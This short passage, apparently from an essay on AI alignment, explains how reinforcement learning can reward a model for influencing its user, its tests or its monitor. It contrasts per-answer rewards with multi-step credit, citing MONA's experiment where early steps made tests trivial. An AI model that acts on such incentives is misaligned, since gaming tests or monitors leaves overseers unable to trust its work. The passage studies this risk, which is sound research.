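Reinforcement learning removes the protection. If a developer had the model write its own documents and rewarded it for finding them predictable, the model would do best by opening every one with "Dear". Real rewards also arrive after the model has acted, so training strengthens whatever actions led to them, including actions that changed the user, the tests or the monitor. If each answer is rewarded separately and gets no credit for later rewards, the model has an incentive to exert only the influence that a single answer can have. When one reward covers a task of many steps, early steps can earn credit for making later ones easier to pass, as the trivial tests did in MONA's first experiment.
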